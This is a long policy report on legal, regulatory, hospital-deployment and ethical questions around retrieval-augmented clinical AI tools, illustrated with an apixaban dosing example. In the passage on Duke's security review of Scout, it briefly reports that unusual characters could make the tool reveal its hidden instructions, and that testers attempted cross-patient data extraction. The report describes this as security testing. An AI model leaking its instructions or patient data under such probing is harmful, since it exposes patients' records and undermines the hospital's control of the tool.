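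The provider groups' view fits the first three rows but goes too far as a general rule. A developer cannot know about tablets that a patient got from another clinic and never mentioned. If developers had to pay for every bad outcome, they might make their systems refuse hard questions, and doctors would have less reason to ask patients what they take.

In the Boston case, the maker should bear most of the cost because one routine test would have exposed the missing warning. The doctor deserves a smaller share, since the warning was in the document she had open. Many American states let a jury divide fault in roughly this way, so they need no new statute. But the jury would need evidence of how the error arose, and CPI points out that investigators may struggle to establish even which software version was running.

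If the tool's citations had shown the label's dosing rule and interaction warning side by side, the doctor could have caught the error in seconds, and it would be much fairer to blame her for missing it. In June 2026, the AMA's delegates voted to seek standards for how AI decision support attributes its evidence (Physicians Practice, 2026).

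## What must hospitals and clinicians do when they deploy the tool?

A hospital that gives its doctors a RAG tool has its own duties, most of which apply whether or not the tool is a medical device. In the United States, civil rights and privacy law bind nearly every hospital, and some states require doctors to tell patients about AI or to review what it writes, but local testing and monitoring are mostly voluntary. European hospitals already follow stricter privacy law, and in August 2028 the AI Act will add duties for those that use AI devices. In England, a hospital must write a safety case before it switches the tool on.

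### Discrimination through a decision tool

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive money from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes almost every hospital. A 2024 regulation under that section, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, whether automated or not. This includes paper flowcharts as well as the literature and record versions of the dosing tool.

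Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a hospital must:

- not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of these tools;
- make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics;
- make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The ban took effect on July 5, 2024, and the other two duties on May 1, 2025, according to a letter from HHS's civil rights office, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025).

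The dosing tool explicitly uses age, one of these characteristics, because the apixaban label counts being 80 or over towards the lower dose. This does not make the tool unlawful. HHS expects to examine the use of race more closely than the use of age, which more often has a clinical reason and may need little mitigation. The hospital can record that the age threshold comes from the label.

The use of race is harder to spot. Many American charts still contain kidney-function estimates from an older equation that gave Black patients a higher result for the same creatinine. HHS uses this equation as an example because it led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. The apixaban dose should not change, since the label uses creatinine itself. But if the tool summarised five years of kidney function, it could put old adjusted values beside new unadjusted ones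 and make a Black patient's kidney function appear to have declined when it had not. The hospital could look for such problems by changing only the recorded race in a set of test charts and comparing the answers.

HHS judges reasonable efforts case by case. A large hospital with an IT department has to do more than a small practice. HHS also considers whether the hospital customised the tool or used it as the developer intended. The letter suggests asking vendors about inputs, keeping a register of tools, letting staff override them, and auditing them in use, but requires none of these.

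The regulation remains in force except for the parts on gender identity, which a federal court struck down in October 2025. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rest. HHS's *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) withdrew several other documents but not the letter on AI.

A third change may weaken it. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. HHS will no longer use the disparate impact test, under which unequal results can count as discrimination without proof of intent. The Section 1557 regulation takes some of its prohibitions from the Title VI rules, so a complaint about race that rests only on unequal results is probably now harder to win. The duties to identify risky tools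 and reduce the risk are separate, and a hospital should assume that they still apply.

### What the record-system vendor has to disclose

Federal health-IT rules could give hospitals some of the information they need about a tool's inputs. According to Covington (2026), developers of certified health IT must provide detailed "source attributes" for predictive decision support, including AI, that they supply as part of the certified product. The federal health-IT office, ASTP/ONC, calls this a model card. The requirement does not cover tools that a hospital builds itself or buys separately.

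On December 29, 2025, HHS published a proposed rule, known as HTI-5, that would abolish this requirement. The rule would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, one of them to drop the model card, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows the model card change taking effect on the date of a final rule. ASTP/ONC still listed HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026.

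The law firm Reed Smith reports that ASTP/ONC gives two reasons for proposing to end the model card requirement: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Doctors probably do not read model cards between appointments, but the hospital's purchasing and safety staff are more likely to, because they have to find out which tools use race or age. If the proposal becomes final, developers will no longer have to give hospitals this information, but HHS will still judge hospitals partly on what they learned from developers. A hospital that wants the information should require it in its contract with the developer now.

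### Guidance from the accreditor

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, notes that it is not binding. CHAI says hospitals may interpret its advice on local validation and monitoring flexibly.

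In June 2026, CHAI followed this with detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the five areas the certification examines: governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the certification assesses the organisation, not individual products or uses. A certified hospital could therefore still run a tool that gives wrong apixaban doses, though it should be better able to notice the errors.

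### State laws on disclosure and review

California's AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, applies when a hospital or practice uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information. The hospital or practice must state that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed.

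A California doctor who looks up a dose in the record version owes the patient no notice under this law, because only she sees the answer. If the tool drafts a portal message telling the man to take 5 mg, she can review it and send it without the notice, or send it unreviewed with the notice. The exemption for reviewed messages gives hospitals a good reason to have people read the drafts, but the law sets no standard for how carefully they must read them.

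Texas law applies more directly to the dosing question. Under SB 1188, in force since September 1, 2025, practitioners may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell their patients that they use it. The law also requires hospitals to keep electronic health records physically in the United States, and a cautious hospital would keep the tool's index there too.

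A second Texas law, HB 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. A provider who uses an AI system in a health service or treatment must disclose this to the patient by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. A plain notice at registration is probably the simplest way to comply, though patients would learn little from it about any particular decision.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a Texas hospital must follow both laws unless Congress or a court displaces them.

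### Duties in the EU and the UK

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do. A hospital that uses the record version will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the tool, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it presents a risk;
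- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell affected staff and their representatives before it introduces the system.

These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other high-risk rules, in August 2028 for medical devices and December 2027 for Annex III systems such as emergency triage. Article 26 also requires deployers to inform the people affected by decisions, but only for Annex III systems. It therefore doesn't require notice to a patient whose doctor uses the dosing tool, though Texas law does for patients in that state.

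The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and also covers the literature version. National law adds other duties. For example, Germany allows hospitals to use a medical device only for its intended purpose and with properly instructed staff.

The English standard DCB0160 applies to health IT in the NHS, including software that is not a medical device. Before launch, the hospital must appoint a registered clinician with suitable training as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and explain in a report why the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer does the same for the product under a companion standard, DCB0129. For the dosing tool, the hospital's log might list an outdated weight or an American label as hazards, with the control for each. The hospital must review the log when it changes the system.

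NHS England's April 2025 guidance on generative AI, which covers scribes, expects hospitals to meet these safety standards, assess data protection and have clinicians check the output. A hospital could reasonably do the same for a record assistant. In Great Britain, the maker can register the record version without an outside check, so the hospital's safety case may be the tool's first independent examination.

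### Searching charts without exposing them

The US privacy law HIPAA requires the tool's maker to have a Business Associate Agreement with the hospital, and another with the foundation-model supplier if that supplier receives patient data. The hospital must also analyse the security risks, control access and keep audit records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for using health data, a contract with each company that processes the data, and an impact assessment before large-scale use. The UK has kept nearly the same rules.

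A RAG tool gives staff another way to access patient records. Suppose a hospital hides psychiatric notes from most staff, and a doctor without access asks whether the patient takes sedatives. If the index ignores the restriction, the tool may retrieve a hidden note and summarise it for her. The software should therefore check permissions before it searches, because if it only blocks the citation afterwards, the model has already processed the note.

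The university hospital Saint-Luc in Brussels relies on its record system to limit what its RAG assistant can retrieve. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that the assistant receives an access token for one user and one patient each time it opens, and can fetch only what that user may already see. The hospital runs the language model on its own $400,000 server, so no patient data leave its network.

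Yeh and colleagues report that Duke's security review of Scout found three weaknesses, which Duke resolved before the wider launch. The standalone version relied on the main record system to control who could open which chart and did not check permissions itself. Unusual characters could make Scout reveal more of its hidden instructions than intended, and its audit logs needed independent verification. Testers also tried to extract data across patients and failed.

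The logs are sensitive too, because they contain patient data and show what doctors were unsure about. Duke tells users that it logs their activity for safety, quality and product development, and it stores prompts and responses in a protected index. Deleting logs quickly would protect privacy but make a wrong dose harder to trace. The AI Act's six-month minimum looks short when patients in Texas generally have two years to bring a malpractice claim. A hospital could keep the logs longer but let only a small safety team read them.

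Doctors also type questions into tools their hospital has not approved. Under HIPAA, a hospital can treat information as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier and does not know that the rest could identify the patient. "Man, 78, 70 kg, creatinine 2.2" normally meets this standard, but adding his name, record number or admission date would make it identifiable. If the doctor enters those details in a consumer account with no Business Associate Agreement, the hospital must presume a breach and notify the patient within 60 days, unless it can show a low probability that the data were compromised. Under the GDPR, which has no such list, information is personal data if anyone is reasonably likely to identify the person from it. The hospital must notify the data protection authority of a reportable breach within 72 hours.

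A ban on outside tools works better when the hospital offers an equally convenient alternative. Stanford first gave staff a secure chatbot on a separate website, but having to copy text from the chart discouraged people from using it. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement, ChatEHR, which works inside the record system.

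### How Duke introduced Scout

Duke's rollout of Scout is the best documented for a tool close to the record version, although Scout does not recommend treatment. It began with a randomised trial in seven specialties from September to December 2025. Scout cut task time by 37.6%, and its answers were no worse in accuracy, completeness or relevance, within margins set in advance. A manual review of 187 claims found no invented content, although by the rule of three the true rate of invented claims could be as high as about 1.6%.

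A limited launch overlapped with the trial and started with 213 users, who had given research consent and completed training. The security review ran from January to April 2026, and the committee that oversees decision support then confirmed its approval. On July 9, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, requiring each user to finish a course of about 11 minutes first. Over the next 29 days, 1,768 people used it for the first time.

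Staged testing caught two serious faults. In April 2026, clinicians checking a discharge-summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, first in that task and later across Scout. No affected summary had entered a patient's chart.

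The other fault, found in May, could have let Scout answer without evidence. A search component could fail halfway through a task, after the system had already checked that it had sources. Duke moved the check to just before the final answer and added two automated tests that run before every release.

Users can save their instructions as reusable tasks, and Duke requires more evidence as more people use a task. One person may use a task freely if they check each output. To share it with up to about five people, the team needs more than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance across at least five patient cases. With only five cases, the task has to pass all five, and a task that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all five 24% of the time. Sharing with larger groups requires at least 30 test runs. Of 752 saved tasks, two had completed approval for the whole health system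 by August 2026.

Duke's own staff built, ran and evaluated Scout. They had no complete record of incidents and did not establish its effect on safety, so the figures show that the rollout was orderly but don't show that patients benefited.

### Nine steps for a hospital in Houston

The table shows which steps are required and which are only advisable for a hospital in Houston that wants to buy the record version.

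| Step | What the hospital does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists its decision tools and notes which use age, sex, race or disability | Law for finding tools with these inputs; good practice for a full list |
| Classification | Asks which FDA exclusion or policy the company relies on | Good practice |
| Contract | Signs a Business Associate Agreement and secures notice of model changes | Law for the agreement; good practice for the notice |
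| Local test | Runs the tool on its own charts before doctors rely on it | Accreditation guidance |
| Access control | Limits searches to what each user may see, and keeps audit records | Law |
| Training | Teaches doctors the tool's limits, how to review its output and what to tell patients | Law for the review and disclosure themselves; accreditation guidance for the teaching |
| Monitoring | Checks samples of answers and repeats the tests after changes | Accreditation guidance; law for continuing to look for discrimination risks |
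| Reporting | Reports privacy breaches, serious device injuries and near misses | Law for breaches and for injuries from regulated devices; accreditation guidance for near misses |
| Withdrawal | Switches the tool off, warns users and recovers patient data | Law for returning or destroying the data where feasible; good practice for the rest |

Berlin hospitals are already legally required to take more of these steps, including a data protection assessment before launch and measures to improve staff's understanding of AI. Article 26 will add duties to monitor the tool and suspend it when it presents a risk.

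When the hospital classifies the tool, it should also write down what doctors may use it for. For example, it could allow doctors to use the tool for routine prescribing but not for reversing apixaban in a bleeding patient. The contract should give the hospital access to the retrieved passages as well as the answers, and specify whether the company may train models on the hospital's data.

For the local test, pharmacists could work out the correct dose for recent patients without seeing the tool's answers. The cases should include an outdated weight, a ketoconazole prescription from another clinic, and a dose written in prose. Duke's ban on calculating doses would not suit a tool meant to propose them, so the hospital has to test dose calculation directly. It should also check that every type of document reaches the index. In the Brussels pilot, one reported omission happened because the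 system had not indexed pathology results correctly.

Training should cover how far back the tool searches. After Duke removed its shortcut for searching a patient's whole history, users could still search older records by entering the dates themselves, but doctors have to know that this step is necessary.

A feedback button is not enough for monitoring. In Brussels, doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers (5.8%) during the pilot, and the volume of feedback fell after the wider launch. If the Houston tool gave ten wrong answers in a month and doctors had a 5.8% chance of reporting each one, there would be a 55% chance that the hospital heard about none of them. Doctors may report obvious mistakes more often, but plausible mistakes are more dangerous.

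Stanford checks a sample of ChatEHR's output instead. ChatEHR loads the selected parts of a record into the prompt rather than searching for passages, so its error rate may differ from a RAG tool's. Shah and colleagues used an automated method to check 719 summaries from ChatEHR's first three months of general use. They found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries contained at least two unsupported claims. In the earlier pilot, typical errors included putting events in the wrong order and confusing laboratory values, either of which could mislead a doctor choosing a dose.

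The Houston hospital can also monitor apixaban dosing without reading any chats. A weekly report could list every patient whose prescribed dose does not match the label's rule on age, weight, creatinine and interacting drugs. A pharmacist would check whether the doctor had a good reason or had followed a wrong answer from the tool. This would catch unreported errors, and a small hospital could do it without data scientists.

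The hospital should decide before launch what would make it switch the tool off. One reasonable rule is to suspend dosing answers whenever the tool causes a wrong anticoagulant dose, until someone has found the reason. Staff should save the logs first, use them to find and contact doctors who received similar answers, and make sure everyone can still find the drug label without the tool.

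## What do medical ethics codes ask beyond the law?

Medical ethics codes set higher standards than the law for fairness, openness with patients and clinical skill. A company can legally build its corpus mostly from American research, and in many places a doctor can use the tool without telling the patient. The law also allows the company to sell drug advertisements beside the tool's answers, and the codes contain little about advertising. Nobody can enforce the codes against a software company.

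### The main texts and who enforces them

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models, which can take in images and other data as well as text. The guidance also covers text-only language models. It builds on six principles from 2021, which BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) summarises as autonomy, safety, transparency, accountability, equity and sustainability. Most of the WHO guidance's recommendations are for governments, which are not required to follow them.

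Doctors' organisations go into more detail about clinical work. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) relies on the "physician-in-the-loop" principle, under which a licensed physician must review every AI output before it affects care and must make the final decision. The World Medical Association (2025) reports that delegates from 54 national medical associations attended the assembly that adopted the statement. Each association decides whether to include the statement in its own code.

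In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted several policies on AI. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that the AMA will promote tools that show doctors the source and strength of the evidence behind an answer. These policies mostly commit the AMA to lobbying, teaching and helping to draft standards, so they place few duties on individual doctors. The AMA can expel a member who breaks its separate Code of Medical Ethics, but most American doctors are not members, and only a state board can take away a licence.

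The table shows what the three organisations want from each party.

| Text | Developers | Hospitals | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance | Disclose the training data and known failures | Keep the tool out of settings that its data do not fit | Tell patients when a model has informed a decision |
| World Medical Association statement | Design the tool with practising physicians | Validate it, monitor it and plan for outages | Review every output, keep up skills and report incidents |
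| AMA policy | Show the sources and grade the evidence, depending on the tool | Keep AI under the treating physician's direction | Disclose and document AI that directly affects care |

The National Academy of Medicine, a US advisory body, wrote *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) for the whole field. The code contains ten principles and six commitments, one of which is to share evidence about AI's performance openly. The academy does not expect "wholesale adoption" and offers the code as a reference point for organisations that write their own rules. When it consulted on a draft, only about half of respondents thought the principles and commitments were enough to focus attention and action on the issues they expected.

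The newest text is a position paper from the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine. The ACP announced it in *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (August 31, 2026). According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the ACP thought that earlier guidance dealt mainly with how institutions govern algorithms and too little with what doctors owe the patients they are treating.

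Some of these expectations are stricter than the law. For example, the WHO thinks a developer that does not want its model used in medicine should stop other companies from building health products on it. The developer should also either block medical questions or attach a clear warning to each medical answer and direct the user to proper help. A line on a help page saying the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" falls well short of these recommendations.

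A code can gain legal force indirectly if a hospital copies the code's terms into a contract or an expert witness cites it as evidence of good practice. The WHO also advises governments to use their buying power to get such terms into contracts, which would help countries that have no regulator able to assess these tools.

### Whose evidence is in the corpus?

The codes deal mostly with the data used to train a model. The World Medical Association wants developers to be open about the origin, diversity and quality of training datasets so that others can check whether the data represent the patients. A RAG tool can meet that standard and still search a narrow corpus. The AI Act's data rules leave the same gap. The ethical reason for openness applies at least as strongly to the corpus, because the tool writes its answers from it.

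Paragi's *OpenEvidence* lists the company's content partners as of April 2026. Besides the New England Journal of Medicine and the JAMA journals, they include an American network of cancer centres and American societies for cardiology, diabetes and emergency medicine. Cochrane, an international publisher of systematic reviews, is also on the list. These are good sources, but much of their advice assumes American drugs, tests and hospitals. This can lead to what the WHO calls contextual bias. For example, a doctor whose clinic has no CT scanner may ask about a suspected stroke and get a plan that begins with a scan.

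Language is another barrier. A national guideline published only in Portuguese may be missing from the corpus, or may rank below an English paper that is less relevant to local patients.

Some patients are missing from the research itself. The main trial of apixaban excluded people with a creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL or a creatinine clearance below 25 mL/min. The 78-year-old man, with a creatinine of 2.2 and a clearance of 27, would only just have qualified. If his creatinine rose to 2.6, a tool could still quote a dose from the label, with every sentence faithful to its source. The doctor would not learn that the trial had excluded patients like him unless the tool's answer included that fact.

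Paywalls also limit what the tool can find. Without a licence, a company may have only a paper's abstract, which often omits details about side effects and who could take part in the study. Paragi notes that OpenEvidence negotiated each of its agreements separately, so a small competitor would struggle to match them. A tool for a poorer country might therefore have a worse corpus even if it used the same language model.

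To make its tool fairer, a company could publish a breakdown of its corpus by country, language and date, rank a hospital's national guidelines first, and warn doctors when the cited trials excluded patients like theirs. Fairness cannot mean an equal number of papers from every country, because research is unevenly spread and some of it is poor. The WHO adds that a hospital should not use a tool in a setting where it knows bias makes the tool unsuitable. On that view, the hospital in Berlin should keep dosing answers switched off until the European labels are in the corpus.

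### Who pays for the answers?

OpenEvidence is free to American doctors because drug companies pay to advertise to them. Paragi puts the price of these ads at between $70 and more than $1,000 per thousand views, and OpenEvidence's annual advertising revenue at $100 million to $150 million. With about 20 million consultations a month, it earns roughly 40 to 60 cents in advertising per consultation. These figures are estimates from public reporting, not audited accounts.

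OpenEvidence bought Amaro, an advertising-technology company, in September 2025, and can now show advertisements that match a user's question, such as one for a diabetes drug after a search about diabetes. OpenEvidence states that its information and advertising systems are "fully unconnected". Paragi found no independent audit of this claim and no published evidence that advertisers have influenced the answers.

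An advertisement can influence a doctor even if the answer beside it is unbiased. This matters little when she asks for the dose of a drug she has already chosen, but more when she asks which anticoagulant to prescribe, because the answer may list several reasonable options next to an advertisement for one of them.

The main defence of advertising in the tool is that medical journals have carried drug advertisements for generations. The money also makes the tool free for clinics that could not afford a rival such as UpToDate, which carries no advertising and costs about $500 a year per user. But unlike a journal advertisement, one in the tool reaches a doctor while she is deciding what to prescribe, which is probably why advertisers pay so much.

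Existing law covers parts of the problem. In the United States, drug advertisements must be truthful and must balance benefits with risks, but this duty falls mainly on the drug company. Federal law makes it a crime to pay someone to recommend a drug that a federal health programme covers. In 2020, the record-system company Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, partly because it had taken money from an opioid maker to design alerts that encouraged opioid prescriptions. Paragi stresses that nobody accuses OpenEvidence of anything comparable. In the EU, companies may advertise prescription drugs to professionals but not to the public, so in Berlin an apixaban advertisement could appear in the record version but not the patient version.

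Under the World Medical Association's statement, a company may use data that identify a clinician, such as her prescribing patterns, only for clinical, educational or quality purposes that she has agreed to. Commercial analytics need separate ethical review and consent. Choosing advertisements from a named doctor's questions would be hard to reconcile with these rules, although the statement doesn't mention advertising.

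Licensing deals create a less visible conflict of interest. The AMA wants to help set standards for evidence attribution, but it also publishes the JAMA journals, which license their full text to OpenEvidence, the most prominent product those standards would cover. JAMA also published the large study of OpenEvidence's use. Its editors are independent of the AMA, and there is no sign that the licence affected the study, but readers should know about the licence. A company could also rank its licensing partners' papers above better ones, and a doctor would have no way to tell.

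An auditor could test whether advertising changes the answers by asking the same thousand questions before and during a campaign and counting how often the tool names the advertised drug first. To measure whether an advertisement changes what doctors prescribe, the company would have to hide it from a random group of doctors and compare prescriptions. Until someone does this, the simplest safeguard is to stop matching advertisements to clinical questions. A hospital that accepts OpenEvidence's free connection to its records should also ask whether advertisements will appear there and whether anything in a patient's chart can affect them.

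### Should doctors tell patients, or ask them?

Most of the codes favour telling patients when AI is used in their care. The AMA's 2023 principles call for disclosure when AI directly affects care, medical decisions or the record, Imaging Technology News reported. *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) says the ACP leaves the details to the doctor's judgement but favours "erring on the side of disclosure" because AI is new and patients are worried. Only a few of these expectations have become law, in states such as Texas and California.

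The ACP cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans had concerns. Psychiatric Times describes them as uncomfortable with a doctor who relies on AI, and epocrates as worried that AI would harm their relationship with clinicians. Both descriptions fit a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022, in which 60% reported that discomfort and 57% reported the worry about relationships. That survey is now old, and its questions were about AI that diagnoses disease and recommends treatment, so people may feel differently about a doctor who uses AI to look up a drug label.

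Patients may also resent finding out later that AI was used. In January 2026, Verite News reported that LCMC Health, a hospital group in New Orleans, was not explicitly telling patients that an AI scribe recorded and analysed their visits. The hospitals replied that Louisiana law requires only one party's consent to a recording. That may fully answer the legal question, but it does not address why patients would want to know.

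The main argument against disclosing AI use is that doctors have never announced which textbook or website they consulted. Patients would also learn almost nothing from a general notice, because it would apply to most visits. According to HCN, an AMA survey found that 81% of physicians used AI in their practices in 2026. Some patients might also refuse a tool that would have helped them.

That argument works well for the literature version of the dosing tool, which resembles a reference work. It is weaker for the record version, which reads the patient's private chart and proposes a treatment. Disclosing the use of this version can also make care safer. If the doctor tells the patient that the software found no antifungal drug in his chart, he can reply that another clinic prescribed ketoconazole last week.

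Asking patients to consent to the use of AI is harder to justify than telling them about it, because consent means little if they cannot refuse. The WHO warns that refusal may become impossible once hospitals build AI into ordinary care. The World Medical Association wants patients to be able to request a human-only assessment where feasible. When patients cannot understand the technical details, it accepts "consent for governance", in which they trust the doctor, the hospital and the regulator to supervise the tool.

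Its fallback for patients who cannot refuse is to keep their data "anonymous and non-traceable". This does not work for an assistant that reads patient records, because the tool has to identify whose chart it is reading and the hospital needs traceable logs to find patients who received a wrong dose. A better rule would be to tell patients about the version that reads their records and let them object to it where the doctor can reasonably check the dose herself.

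### Do doctors lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain part of the fall.

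There is much less evidence on RAG tools. The CORA and NOHARM studies measured how doctors performed with AI available, so they cannot show what happens to doctors' skills after a year of use. To find out, researchers would have to test doctors without the tool before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with colleagues who had not used it.

Paragi reports that physicians who reviewed OpenEvidence's answers rated them 3.75 out of 4 for relevance but only 1.95 for their effect on the clinical decision. The tool mostly confirmed what the doctor already thought. That is useful to an experienced doctor, but a trainee who consults it before forming her own view has nothing to confirm and may never learn to form one, a problem medical educators call never-skilling.

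Some loss of skill is harmless, and few patients suffer because their doctors no longer memorise every dose. The skills that matter are those doctors need when the tool is wrong or unavailable. A RAG tool may weaken the most important of these, which is noticing the tool's errors. If the tool usually reminds a doctor about the ketoconazole interaction, she may forget it and then not notice when the warning is missing. She also gets little practice at catching errors. If she asks ten dosing questions a week and one answer in a hundred is wrong, she will see a wrong answer about once every ten weeks.

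The ACP considers deskilling an ethical problem as well as an educational one, because patients are harmed when the system makes an error that the doctor can no longer recognize. The World Medical Association wants hospitals to provide regular skills practice, including simulations, and to have a documented plan for working without AI. A hospital using the dosing tool could hold a short session twice a year in which doctors review ten answers, some with plausible but wrong citations. Trainees could write down their own dose before seeing the tool's.

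### Must a human always remain responsible?

The World Medical Association states that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician". The argument for this has four steps:

1. Someone must answer to the patient for a treatment decision, and software cannot.
2. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if she has the knowledge to judge the advice, the time to check it and the real power to refuse it.
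3. The clinician who uses the tool has all three.
4. The clinician is therefore responsible.

The ACP supports the first step, arguing that AI cannot be accountable to patients or form a relationship with them. Few people would reject the second step, which is a common view of blame. Most of the dispute is about the third step.

The World Medical Association expects doctors to review every AI output. Doctors often lack the knowledge to do this, because many of their questions fall outside their own field, which is partly why they ask. They are also short of time. A doctor who asks 20 questions a day and needs three minutes to check each answer properly has to find an extra hour a day.

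A doctor's power to refuse the tool's answers is the hardest condition to judge from outside. She may be formally free to overrule the tool, while her hospital sets her schedule on the assumption that she will accept its answers. She may also worry that if she overrules the tool and is wrong, a lawyer will use the log against her. The World Medical Association recognises some of this pressure. It opposes using clinicians' data to penalise them and making the use of AI a condition of a licence or of payment.

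When these conditions fail, the principle can put the blame on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the impact of a crash, and this person protects the technology and its maker by absorbing the blame. A company may prefer that a doctor approve each answer, because she can then be blamed for an error she could not have noticed.

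One can fairly reply that a doctor who opens a website on her own initiative chooses to use the tool, and can decline to use it for questions she cannot check. That reply is much less fair when the hospital has put the tool's answer on every prescription screen.

A stronger reply is that a doctor can be answerable for a decision without deserving blame for it. The doctor in Boston owes her patient an explanation, treatment for the bleed and an effort to prevent a repeat, even if the company's search was mainly at fault. A patient needs one person who will do these things, and should not have to work out which supplier failed. The WHO suggests that governments consider funds that compensate patients without requiring proof of fault, which would also reduce the pressure to find someone to blame.

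The World Medical Association gives physicians final responsibility, but it also calls for accountability to be "shared and proportional" to each party's role in design, deployment and use. These positions are consistent only if "final responsibility" means the duty to answer to the patient, and not all of the blame. Courts may not read it that way, so the association should make the distinction explicit.

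The American Medical Association (AMA) faces a similar tension. It wants autonomous tools to work only at the treating physician's direction, but it "strongly opposed efforts to create new physician liability" for AI, according to its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024). Physicians who want that authority can reasonably refuse blame for hidden defects, but not for errors they had the time and knowledge to catch.

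The principle therefore holds when a doctor can check the answer. If she cannot, the hospital or company that put her in that position should give her a way to check it or accept more of the blame.

### What is the cost of withholding the tool?

The codes pay more attention to the harm a tool might do than to the harm of going without it, though both affect patients. Physicians using CORA changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If the same happened in practice, a hospital that refused such a tool because of the new errors would also lose the corrections.

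The case for use is strongest where specialists and journals are scarce. If a rural clinic with no subscriptions and no cardiologist within a day's travel rejects the tool, its patients will still not get a specialist's opinion, so the tool should be compared with the care they would otherwise receive. The World Medical Association wants useful tools to be accessible worldwide. The ACP warns against withholding AI from particular groups over fears of bias, because developers would then collect less data about those patients and the tool may get worse for them.

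But the same places have the least protection against errors. The corpus may not reflect local diseases and drugs, and there may be nobody nearby who can spot a bad answer. The CORA physicians worked in their own field, so their gains may not carry over to a general clinic. The WHO also cautions governments against buying AI instead of things that would help patients more, such as basic medicines.

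Under its physician-in-the-loop principle, the World Medical Association wants a licensed physician, "rather than any user", to review every output. Nurses run many rural clinics without a doctor on site, so the principle, taken literally, would deny the tool to the clinics that may need it most. A workable compromise would let nurses use the tool alone for low-risk questions when a local guideline supports the answer, and require a call to a doctor before anyone starts or changes an anticoagulant.
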